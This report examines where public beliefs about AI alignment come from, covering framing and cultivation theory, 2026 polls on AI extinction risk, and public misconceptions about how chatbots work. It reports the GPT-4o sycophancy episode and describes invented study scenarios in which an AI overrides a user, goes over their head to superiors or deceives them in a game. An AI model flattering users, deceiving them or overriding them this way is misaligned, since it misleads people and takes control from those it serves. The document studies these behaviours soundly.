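# Where the Public's Beliefs About AI Alignment Come From

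## What is AI alignment, and how can a belief about it be traced to a source?

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. Engineers build a chatbot by training a model on large amounts of text, rather than by writing out its behaviour rule by rule. They then score the model's answers and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Alignment is difficult because these scores are a proxy for what the engineers want, and can be wrong.

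Alignment began as a concern of specialists, but many people now have a view on whether AI could escape human control. Few of them got that view from a technical paper. It may have come from films, news stories, company statements, campaigns or their own conversations with chatbots. Tracing a view to its source requires clear terms and care about what different kinds of evidence can show.

### Misalignment, misuse and malfunction

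Suppose a company wants a chatbot that helps people. It can't measure help directly, so it asks users to rate the answers and trains the chatbot to earn high ratings. Users tend to like praise, so flattering answers score well, and after enough training the chatbot calls a weak business plan brilliant. It has become good at what its training rewarded, which was slightly different from what the company wanted. This is misalignment, in which a capable system pursues something other than what its developers and users intended.

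Something close to this happened in April 2025 to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, as well as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The clicks were probably not the only cause, since OpenAI believed that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the launch, most tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, as one would expect with a model that flatters its users. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. In an earlier note about the problem, *Sycophancy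 in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The same chatbot could do harm without being misaligned. A swindler might use it to write charming messages to lonely people and take their savings. This is misuse, because the chatbot does what its user asks and the harmful goal is the swindler's. The chatbot might also give someone the wrong dose of a medicine by mistake. This is a malfunction, meaning harm caused by a system's error or lack of ability.

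Changing the reward may fix the flattery, but it does little to stop the swindler. The distinction also affects what companies test for. At the time of the flattery episode, OpenAI's safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Tests for false statements and deception were used mainly to track progress, and the company had no specific test for flattery before release. It later committed to treating such behaviour as a reason to hold back a launch.

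The International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts loss of control as a malfunction, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. In the summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, malfunctions range from flawed code and misleading medical advice to an AI system operating beyond anyone's control. This grouping may suit a risk register, but it is less useful for studying public beliefs, because a person who thinks AI is too incompetent to trust and a person who thinks it will competently pursue the wrong goal hold nearly opposite views of what AI can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more useful here because it separates defining a system's purpose, building the system and checking that it works as specified. For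 example, a flattering chatbot could pass a check against its specification if the specification was "earn high ratings".

### Mental models and attitudes

A mental model is the picture of how something works that a person uses to explain and predict its behavior. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people carry "small-scale models" of reality and use them to anticipate events and guide decisions. *Reasoning about possibilities* recounts Craik's example of Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears that forecast the tides but looked nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. So a mental model can predict well without resembling the thing it represents. Someone who thinks "the chatbot wants me to like it" will predict flattery fairly well, whether or not it wants anything, but may badly mispredict what it does when no user is present. As Jones, Ross and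 colleagues (2011) point out in *Mental models*, people build these models from their own experiences and perceptions, so two people can easily end up with different ones.

An attitude is an evaluation, such as being for or against something, or worried or calm about it. Suppose Maria and Tom both rate their worry about AI at eight out of ten. Maria expects a machine to become conscious, resent its makers and revolt. Tom expects a company to reward the wrong behaviour in training, put the system in charge of something important, and notice the mistake too late. They would give the same answer in a poll on worry. But proof that a system feels nothing would reassure Maria and not Tom, while independent inspection of training methods might do the reverse.

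Experiments suggest that such pictures can change how people feel about AI without much changing the policies they want. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,702 participants read short descriptions of an AI as autonomous (governing itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Autonomy raised participants' sense of threat more than sentience did, while sentience did more to make them think that AI deserves moral consideration. Autonomy had no effect on policy preferences, and the effects of sentience were inconsistent.

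A person's mental model of AI is usually a better clue to where their beliefs came from than their level of worry. A worry score of eight could have come from anywhere, but the idea that AI turns on people as soon as it becomes conscious at least points towards stories in which that happens. The person may still have heard the story second-hand, from a newspaper or a friend.

### Framing, agenda-setting and cultivation

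Three theories from communication research describe how media might shape such beliefs, and all of them are older than the chatbots.

Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its features stand out and suggest a cause, a culprit or a remedy. The sociologist Erving Goffman developed the idea in *Frame Analysis* (1974), and Entman (1993), in *Framing*, combined its scattered uses into a definition that many researchers now use. A reporter could use the same facts to present the ChatGPT episode as a software bug, as a company chasing popularity or as a machine manipulating its users, and each version would blame a different party. Entman illustrates the effect of wording with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the experimenters described a programme as saving 200 people, 72 percent of participants chose it over a gamble,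 but only 22 percent did when the same programme was described as letting 400 die. For AI, the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which presenting AI as technological progress raised support for related policies and focusing on risk lowered it. Entman cautions, however, that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own ideas to what they read.

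Agenda-setting theory concerns which issues people think about at all. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw set it out in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), after asking 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most during the 1968 presidential campaign. They argued that the news media's priorities become the public's because readers take the amount and position of coverage as a sign of how much an issue matters. On this account, a month of front-page stories about runaway AI could make the subject seem urgent even to readers who disagree with every article. Later work extended the theory from issues to their attributes. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw note in *Agenda-Setting Research* (2004) that this brought it closer to framing.

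Cultivation is a slower process. George Gerbner and Larry Gross argued in *Living with Television* (1976) that long exposure to the world on the screen shifts people's beliefs about the real one. Their main example was violence. Heavy viewers overestimated how common it was and were more often afraid to walk alone at night. *Violence profile no. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) added the ideas of mainstreaming, in which heavy viewing seemed to draw different groups towards a shared outlook, and resonance, in which it seemed to have more effect on people whose own surroundings resembled the screen. The measured link between viewing and belief is small. Jamieson and Romer (2014), in *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas*, cite a review of two decades of studies that found an average correlation of 0.091, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation between people.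 For social media, *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) found an overall effect size of 0.123 across 66 samples.

### Four kinds of evidence about sources

The simplest way to find out where a belief came from is to ask the person who holds it. People can usually say which films they have seen, where they get their news and whom they trust, and no other method captures what they themselves consider important. They are much less reliable about what caused their beliefs. Someone may forget a film but keep the idea, or prefer to credit a newspaper. The question can also affect the answer. Entman, following the political scientist John Zaller, observes that the wording of a survey question gives most people the considerations they use to answer it. For example, a question that lists films as a possible influence prompts respondents to think of films.

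Researchers can instead measure exposure and belief separately and look for a correlation. This method doesn't require people to know their own influences, but it has a different problem, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether a powerful AI would develop goals of its own, and half of them watch science fiction.

| Share who say yes (invented data) | Science fiction viewers | Non-viewers |
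|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| 40 and over | 30 of 100 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Everyone | 270 of 500 (54%) | 180 of 500 (36%) |

The gap of 18 percentage points in the bottom row arises because viewers are younger than non-viewers, not because the films planted the belief. Viewers under 40 hold the belief exactly as often as non-viewers under 40, and the same is true of the older group. If viewers and non-viewers were each half under 40 and half over, 45 percent of both groups would hold the belief.

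Cultivation theory faced this objection early. Jamieson and Romer recount that when Michael Hughes and Paul Hirsch reanalysed the surveys Gerbner's group had used, the effects disappeared once they controlled for demographic differences. In a Toronto study, the link between viewing and fear disappeared when the analysis included crime in the respondents' neighbourhoods. But researchers can control only for what the survey measured, and controls can't show whether films made people fearful or fearful people chose the films. And if science fiction gives people an interest in technology, and that interest leads to the belief, then controlling for interest would hide a real effect.

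Jamieson and Romer tried to avoid the demographic problem by comparing years instead of people. A country's mix of ages barely changes from one year to the next, so it could hardly explain yearly changes in fear. They counted violent sequences in about 475 hours of popular American television drama from 1972 to 2010 and compared the yearly changes with Gallup polls. In years with more screen violence, more people said they were afraid to walk alone at night, even after allowing for the crime rate, but people were no more likely to think that local crime had risen. If this is right, fiction can change how afraid people are without changing their factual beliefs, which is a reason not to treat fear of AI as evidence of a particular mental model. However, the study had only 25 yearly observations of fear, and some other influence that rose and fell with television violence could have produced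 the same result.

Randomised experiments deal with the age problem more directly. If a coin toss decides which of the 1,000 people watch a film, the two groups will be roughly alike in age, income and prior interests, and even in traits nobody thought to measure. Any later difference too large for chance must come from the film. Pauketat and colleagues ran experiments of this kind, using short descriptions instead of films. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports a more elaborate design, in which participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of text and answered again. Four packets covered either chatbot models or recommendation systems, in either plain language or anthropomorphic language, which gives a machine human thoughts or feelings. A fifth, called "Doomsday", contained articles about severe risks to society. Comparing how answers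 changed across packets separates the effect of the wording from the effect of answering twice.

Such experiments don't show how much of this happens outside them. Participants read what the researchers give them, in an amount the researchers choose, and usually answer soon afterwards. We can learn little from the effect of one packet of reading about how often people meet similar text, whether the change lasts a month, or what twenty years of films have done. It is also not always clear that the text created the belief. Pauketat and colleagues write of "activating" mental models, and a paragraph about a self-governing machine may simply remind readers of an image they acquired long ago, from a source the experiment did not test.

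The fourth kind of evidence compares opinion before and after a public event. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard University in March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, the study's co-author and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. A moderated conversation with counterarguments followed the talk. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI development, if largely unimpeded, would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it.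 Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

This study tested a real talk on a real audience, which few experiments do, and because the surveys were about an hour apart, outside news is unlikely to explain the change in answers. But there was no comparison group that answered both surveys without hearing the talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to give higher numbers, and that people who choose to attend such an event are unusual. Before the talk, attendees' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The survey also asked how likely a catastrophe was, but not how it would come about. An attendee who arrived fearing a conscious machine and left fearing a badly chosen training goal would count as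 unchanged if they gave the same probability both times.

Pollsters can use the same design on a whole country, polling before and after the release of a film or a new AI model. The people polled are more ordinary, but other news in the weeks between the two polls could also change their beliefs. Comparing people who saw the film with people who did not would help, but people chose whether to see it, so the two groups may well differ in age.

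## How worried is the public about AI escaping human control?

In 2026 polls, the share of Americans who see AI as a threat to humanity's survival ranged from about a quarter to about three quarters. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions. More Americans fear people who use AI than AI that acts on its own, and only about a third mention AI when answering an open-ended question about what could end humanity.

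### The polls of autumn 2026

The highest figure, 73 percent, comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults released on 30 September, shortly after leaders of AI companies issued public warnings. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival", while 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

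The question leaves open how the threat would arise. A future system could endanger humanity because it pursues a goal nobody intended, or because a terrorist uses it to design a virus. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm, 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents, and 12 percent had no opinion. Many of the 52 percent may also fear autonomous AI, since they had to choose, but the 73 percent shouldn't be read as the share who expect AI to escape human control.

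CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But harm includes outcomes much less severe than extinction, so someone who expects an AI agent only to empty a few bank accounts could share this worry.

Politico published its own poll on 16 September. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17 percent answered "almost certain", 20 percent "significant" and 26 percent moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Those add up to 63 percent, the figure in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The Express Tribune and Landymore's *The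 Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) both wrote "about two-thirds", which is a little high, since rounding could move the total by at most 1.5 points. "Terrified" exaggerates more, because the largest group within the 63 percent called the risk only moderate. Landymore also reports that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked about the pace of AI instead. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Someone who thinks AI is easy to control, and wants it to stay that way, would give the same answer, so this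 last figure is not a measure of fear.

### How wording changes the result

The same answers to the Politico poll can produce three different headlines, depending on which ones are counted. Counting only the people who answered "almost certain" gives 17 percent. Adding those who saw a significant risk gives 37 percent, and also adding those who saw a moderate risk gives 63 percent.

The questions also differ between polls. The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of those, 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

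| Poll | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, released 30 September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026, in The Express Tribune | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026, in Jain | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

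The same person could belong to all of these majorities. The think tank Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports that the median answer was about 15 percent and the most common answer was about 1 percent. Someone who believes the chance is 15 percent can consistently be concerned, call the risk moderate and deny that extinction is likely. Even someone who answers 1 percent may be concerned, since people insure their houses against smaller risks.

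Wording does not explain the whole gap, because The Argument polled voters rather than all adults, and did so before the company warnings in September. A cleaner comparison comes from April 2023, when the polling company YouGov asked the same 1,000 adult citizens how concerned they were that AI would end the human race and how likely they thought this was. Forty-six percent were at least somewhat concerned, and 44 percent thought it at least somewhat likely. The small difference suggests that results may depend more on whether pollsters count mild answers, such as "somewhat" or "moderate", than on whether they ask about concern or likelihood.

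YouGov ran that survey partly to check an earlier one. Its first poll, of 20,810 adults, had asked about extinction only after mentioning AI that surpasses human intelligence and an open letter's fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics suspected that this had primed people to worry. For the second poll, YouGov dropped the question about AI surpassing human intelligence and asked about extinction before asking about a pause in AI development, the subject of the open letter. It also let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed AI among nine possible threats. In both polls, 46 percent of respondents were concerned.

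In the same survey, YouGov tested whether including arguments in a question changes people's answers. It randomly gave respondents one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57 percent with no arguments, 61 percent with the open letter's warning and 60 percent with the warning and a reply from critics.

The answer options seem to have a larger effect. Politico offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, which left no obvious answer for people who wanted to slow it down. In that poll, 48 percent chose to pause and 31 percent chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 percent wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down.

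Offering a "not sure" option can also affect the results. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63 percent saying "too quickly", nearly the same as in the AP-NORC poll, but 16 percent were not sure and only 19 percent thought the pace was about right. People without a firm view may have chosen "about right" in the AP-NORC poll, although the two polls were eight months apart.

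### What people say when nobody mentions AI

All of these questions name AI, and naming a danger can make people worry about it. In a 2023 survey, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race before mentioning any particular threat, and 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the survey, 66 percent were concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons fears extinction. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific, easily pictured event to be more probable than the general event that includes it.

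Some answers about AI may be non-attitudes, which people make up on the spot because they had no opinion before the poll. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 American adult citizens, 40 percent said they understood the issues surrounding AI "not very much" or "not at all", and 5 percent did not know. Yet only about 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer on whether AI could threaten human survival. People can reasonably fear something they don't understand, so this gap is only weak evidence of non-attitudes. YouGov's two polls in 2023 had matching results, but people answering at random would also produce similar totals twice. A better test would be to ask the same people again a few weeks later.

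Open questions don't suggest AI to respondents. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that sees public awareness as a route to regulation, asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts answers such as "AI", "robots" or "computers" as naming AI, but not "technology". The share who named AI rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in the latest survey, in 2026.

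The Observatory recruits about 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. With samples this small, chance could easily explain the rise from 12 to 15 percent. The latest rise is probably real, but if the samples were random, the true increase could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. The Observatory does not think the 34 percent means much on its own. People who take online studies for money may also hear more about AI than other people do. The upward trend is more trustworthy than the level, since the question and the recruitment stayed the same. The Observatory suspects that faster AI progress and a "rogue AI summer", with heavy media attention, caused the latest increase, but it did not test this.

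In Britain, Elsey and Moss put nearly the same question to 1,452 adults between 31 July and 2 August 2024, also through Prolific, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Nine percent named AI, far behind climate change (58 percent), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42 percent) and pandemics (37 percent). When YouGov gave Britons a list in 2023 and let them choose up to three causes, 17 percent picked robots or AI. People seem to have chosen only about two items from YouGov's list, whereas nearly everyone filled all three spaces in Elsey and Moss's open survey, so one would expect higher percentages in the open survey. That was true of climate change but not of AI.

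Elsey and Moss offer two possible reasons. People may not think of AI on their own but find the danger plausible once they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear that it sounds silly, until seeing it on a list reassures them. The difference matters for tracing where the belief comes from, because the question would have helped to create a weak belief in the first case, whereas in the second people would already have held the belief but found it embarrassing, perhaps because they associate it with science fiction.

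American figures don't show the same pattern. In August 2025, 16 percent of YouGov's respondents picked robots or AI from a list, fewer than the 24 percent who named AI unprompted in the Observatory's survey four months later. The samples differ too much for a firm comparison, but the figures are a reason not to assume that a list always inflates concern about AI.

Elsey and Moss cite an earlier Observatory study in which about 11 percent of Dutch respondents named AI, compared with 7 percent of Americans. If the Dutch sample was as small as the American one, chance could explain the difference. The figures don't suggest that the worry was limited to English-speaking countries, but the Dutch watch a lot of American films and many read English, so they are a poor test of whether it depends on English-language media. More recently, British opinion seems to have moved in the same direction as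 American opinion. After the warnings of September 2026, YouGov published an article headlined *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

Even people who expect the worst may not think about it much. Only 6 percent of The Argument's respondents listed AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. According to the headline of Jain's article, they "don't care". That is harsh, since respondents could pick only two issues and a voter who is behind on the rent may have more pressing concerns. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* also suggests that fear is not most people's first thought about AI. When asked about AI in general, 10 percent of voters said they were afraid or called it dangerous,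 down from 16 percent in 2023, and 1 percent mentioned fears of science fiction.

### Trends since 2023 and the split by ideology

Concern about extinction from AI fell from 46 percent in an April 2023 YouGov survey to 36 percent in a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults reported by MarketingProfs. In early 2026, YouGov found 41 percent concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but that wording is too broad to compare with the earlier figures.

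The averages don't show that liberals have become more worried while conservatives' views have barely changed. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives.

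Opinion on the pace of AI may have split even faster. In a poll of 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's October poll, about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. President Trump had argued against slowing AI development between the two polls, and Republicans may have followed his lead. But the polls used different questions, so some of the change may not be real. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

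Some other surveys show a smaller gap. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, and Landymore reports that the two groups were equally likely to answer "almost certain". In October 2025, Clearer Thinking found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. But that study combined many worries, of which extinction was at most a small part, and the divide may have widened since.

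Democrats were not always the more suspicious party. In late 2024, 56 percent of them had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45 percent of Republicans, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). In YouGov's list question of August 2025, Republicans were also slightly more likely than Democrats to pick AI as a cause of extinction, by 18 to 12 percent. This difference may reflect views on climate change more than views on AI. Fifty-six percent of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans, so Republicans had more choices left for other causes. Elsey and Moss suggested the same explanation for their finding that, in Britain, voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to name AI most often.

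Liberals and conservatives grew up with many of the same films about murderous machines. Those films might help explain why more than 40 percent of both groups were already worried in 2023, but the films didn't change afterwards, so they can't easily explain why only one group had become more worried by 2026. Age can't easily explain this either. Younger Americans lean liberal, and in 2023 adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to worry about AI ending humanity (60 against 30 percent), but liberals as a whole were no more worried than conservatives at the time.

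A better explanation would be something that changed and affected the two groups differently, such as party leaders' statements or the news each side follows. The groups could also have reacted differently to the same message. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Some liberals may also have come to distrust the companies or the government that oversees them, without changing their view of what AI might do.

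People's own use of AI may also affect how worried they are, but the pattern seems to have changed. In 2023, 63 percent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Few people used such tools then, and the frequent users may simply have been younger or more interested in technology. By August 2026, Rutgers found that 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI in general, almost the same as the 50 percent among all Americans.

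## How do people think AI works, and how do they explain its bad behaviour?

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question. Forty-five percent thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21 percent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 percent thought a person in the background writes each answer. Only 28 percent correctly answered that it guesses which words should come next based on patterns it has learned. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, calculated these shares from the public dataset. Regular users of AI did no better, with 27 percent answering correctly and 44 percent choosing the database.

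The four shares add up to 100, so people apparently couldn't answer "not sure". A person choosing at random would be right 25 percent of the time, and the survey had a margin of error of 3.2 points, so few of the 28 percent who answered correctly may have known the answer. But people weren't simply choosing at random, since far more picked the database than the hidden writer. Some had a reason to pick the database, because many chatbots now search the web before answering, and anyone who has watched one do so has seen it look something up.

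### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model is a very large set of numbers, which engineers adjust during training until the model predicts text well. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 90 percent and "Sydney" 6 percent (made-up figures). Most users will get the right answer, but a few will read, in the same confident tone, that the capital is Sydney, although the software did not retrieve that mistake from a database.

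Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that later training on people's ratings changes the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge, rather than just placing a filter on top of them. This is how ChatGPT could start flattering its users without anyone at OpenAI writing an instruction to praise bad ideas.

Someone who pictures AI as a database will find it hard to imagine it having goals or becoming good at something its makers never intended. A database may contain a wrong entry, but that would be a malfunction. A script can only do what its author wrote, so if it does harm, the author must have been careless or malicious. Searchlight got similar answers when it asked how AI learns to write. Thirty-nine percent of respondents correctly said that AI had read huge amounts of text, but a third thought programmers had written down rules for how to write, and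 23 percent thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Both wrong answers assume that a person decided in advance what the chatbot would do.

Someone could know that chatbots predict words and still wrongly conclude that they can't do much. Lin counts "just autocomplete" among the common misconceptions because it describes how engineers train a model, not what a finished system can do. Developers can connect a model to other software that treats some of its output as commands, carries them out and adds the results to the text before the model runs again. Predicting the next word can then amount to choosing the next action. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Lin also warns against the opposite mistake of taking fluent text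 as evidence of beliefs or desires. A model can be misaligned without having either, because training only has to make the wrong behaviour more probable.

Experience with chatbots seems to give people more confidence than knowledge. In the summer of 2026, Rutgers University researchers asked 5,154 American adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Among daily users, 82 percent said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59 percent of all respondents. But daily users judged only 49 percent of the statements correctly, close to the overall average of 48 percent and the roughly 50 percent expected from random guessing.

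### What people know about false answers

People can know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing why. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,519 American adults that researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison ran in October 2025. Of those surveyed, 66 percent agreed that AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question, and 74 percent agreed that even a definitive answer might be wrong. Because 68 percent also rejected the claim that AI never makes things up if it is connected to the internet, some people's tendency to agree with almost any survey statement can't explain these results. About half had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real.

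Searchlight's figures look worse, with only 51 percent choosing the right meaning of "hallucination", the industry's word for a false answer that a chatbot presents as fact. Twenty-one percent thought it meant that "the AI creates images in its mind", and 18 percent thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the system. Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. The Wisconsin survey suggests that many people do know this but don't know the term, since only 40 percent of respondents said they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating.

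A minority blame the user for false answers. In the Wisconsin survey, 18 percent agreed that AI will always tell the truth if the prompt is well written, and 15 percent agreed that it only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way. About a third neither agreed nor disagreed with each statement, so many people may have no explanation.

Knowing that chatbots make errors does not stop people from relying on them. In Britain, *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that between 63 and 70 percent trusted the accuracy of chatbot information at least somewhat, on subjects from elections to health. In the United States, AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that only 20 percent of adults thought it was easy to check whether information from AI was accurate. The chatbot users interviewed for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* took cited and linked sources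 as a sign of accuracy, and they seem to treat a chatbot much like a reference book that is usually right.

People know less about AI behaviour that looks purposeful. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under half of American adults correctly judge AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer correctly judge its ability to resist being shut down.

### Why people call AI unsafe

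For *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the American polling firm Civiqs asked people to describe in their own words how AI is unsafe, and sorted 4,565 answers by main concern. False or mistaken output was the most common (21 percent), followed by malicious use (14 percent), a lack of control and regulation (12 percent), dependence on AI and the loss of critical thinking (11 percent) and lost jobs (9 percent). Deepfakes and AI becoming autonomous accounted for 8 percent each, and privacy and bias for 7 percent each. The environment and cheating at school made up the rest.

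Deepfakes are mostly misuse, so misuse accounts for about as many answers as false output. The answers that Civiqs quotes from the "lack of control" category are about missing regulation and companies that chase profit, not runaway AI. The clearest fears of misalignment came from the 8 percent who wrote about autonomous AI. Many of them mentioned *The Terminator* or other science fiction, but one expected that in 10 to 15 years AI might "work outside the parameters of its makers".

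The 8 percent figure may understate how many people fear autonomous AI, because Civiqs counted each person once, under the concern they expressed most strongly. Someone who wrote mainly about false answers may also worry about losing control. Civiqs also assumed in its question that AI is unsafe, and left out people who disagreed or were unsure. It used AI to help sort the answers, although its staff reviewed the results. In spring 2026, Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* also let Americans answer in their own words. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, job loss, and misinformation and deepfakes. A few people remarked that even the builders of AI didn't seem to feel in control of it.

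### What counts as AI behaving badly

Short survey answers show what worries people but not how they reason about it. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people, most of them not experts, in video calls scheduled for an hour. The interviews moved from general questions to specific ones. Six people mentioned something negative when explaining what language models are, 14 did when asked what they thought of them, and 26 had an answer when asked directly how AI could be bad. As with the open questions about extinction, people mention the dangers of AI much less often when nobody asks about them.

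Banks sorted the answers to the direct question into acts against reality and acts against humans. Acts against reality included degrading information, for example by making things up (25 mentions), showing bias (10) and being inauthentic, such as by imitating feelings (8). Acts against humans included harming people's welfare (13), limiting their freedom to act (12), performing poorly (9) and breaking the law or helping others break it (4). Fears that AI might take over the world or train itself without human direction were in the same group as complaints about spying on users.

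Participants then looked at seven invented conversations, presented as screenshots of ChatGPT.

| What the AI does | Called it bad (of 28) | Typical complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Tells someone to write a paper without logic or order | 25 | It argues, is no use, or seems broken |
| Blocks a worker's leisure activities for 48 hours to meet a deadline | 21 | It dominates people and goes beyond its role as a tool |
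| Sends a military analysis over the user's head to senior officers | 20 | It acts without permission and resists orders |
| Wins a suspicious coin-toss game with a donation at stake | 20 | It tricks the user and hides how the toss works |
| Belittles someone who asked for a confidence boost | 16 | It hurts the user and ignores the request |
| Invents absurd attractions for a holiday in Hawaii | 15 | It gives false information and could put the user at risk |
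| Reveals that it uses old chats to improve itself and raise profits | 6 | It never got the user's consent |

The blocked computer and the military analysis come closest to misalignment, because in both the AI competently does something its user did not want. But more participants condemned the useless writing advice. The difference is small, but the comments are consistent with it. Five people had mixed feelings about the military analysis, mostly because the AI seemed to be putting safety first. Others found the story unrealistic because they had never seen an AI act on its own. One participant compared AI to a bag full of a company's documents and objected to the blocked computer scenario because "it can't like reach its hands out of the bag".

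In most of the scenarios, some people treated the AI's behaviour as a product defect. They complained that it had failed to do its job, even when it had just done something that looked deliberate, such as insulting somebody or taking control of a computer.

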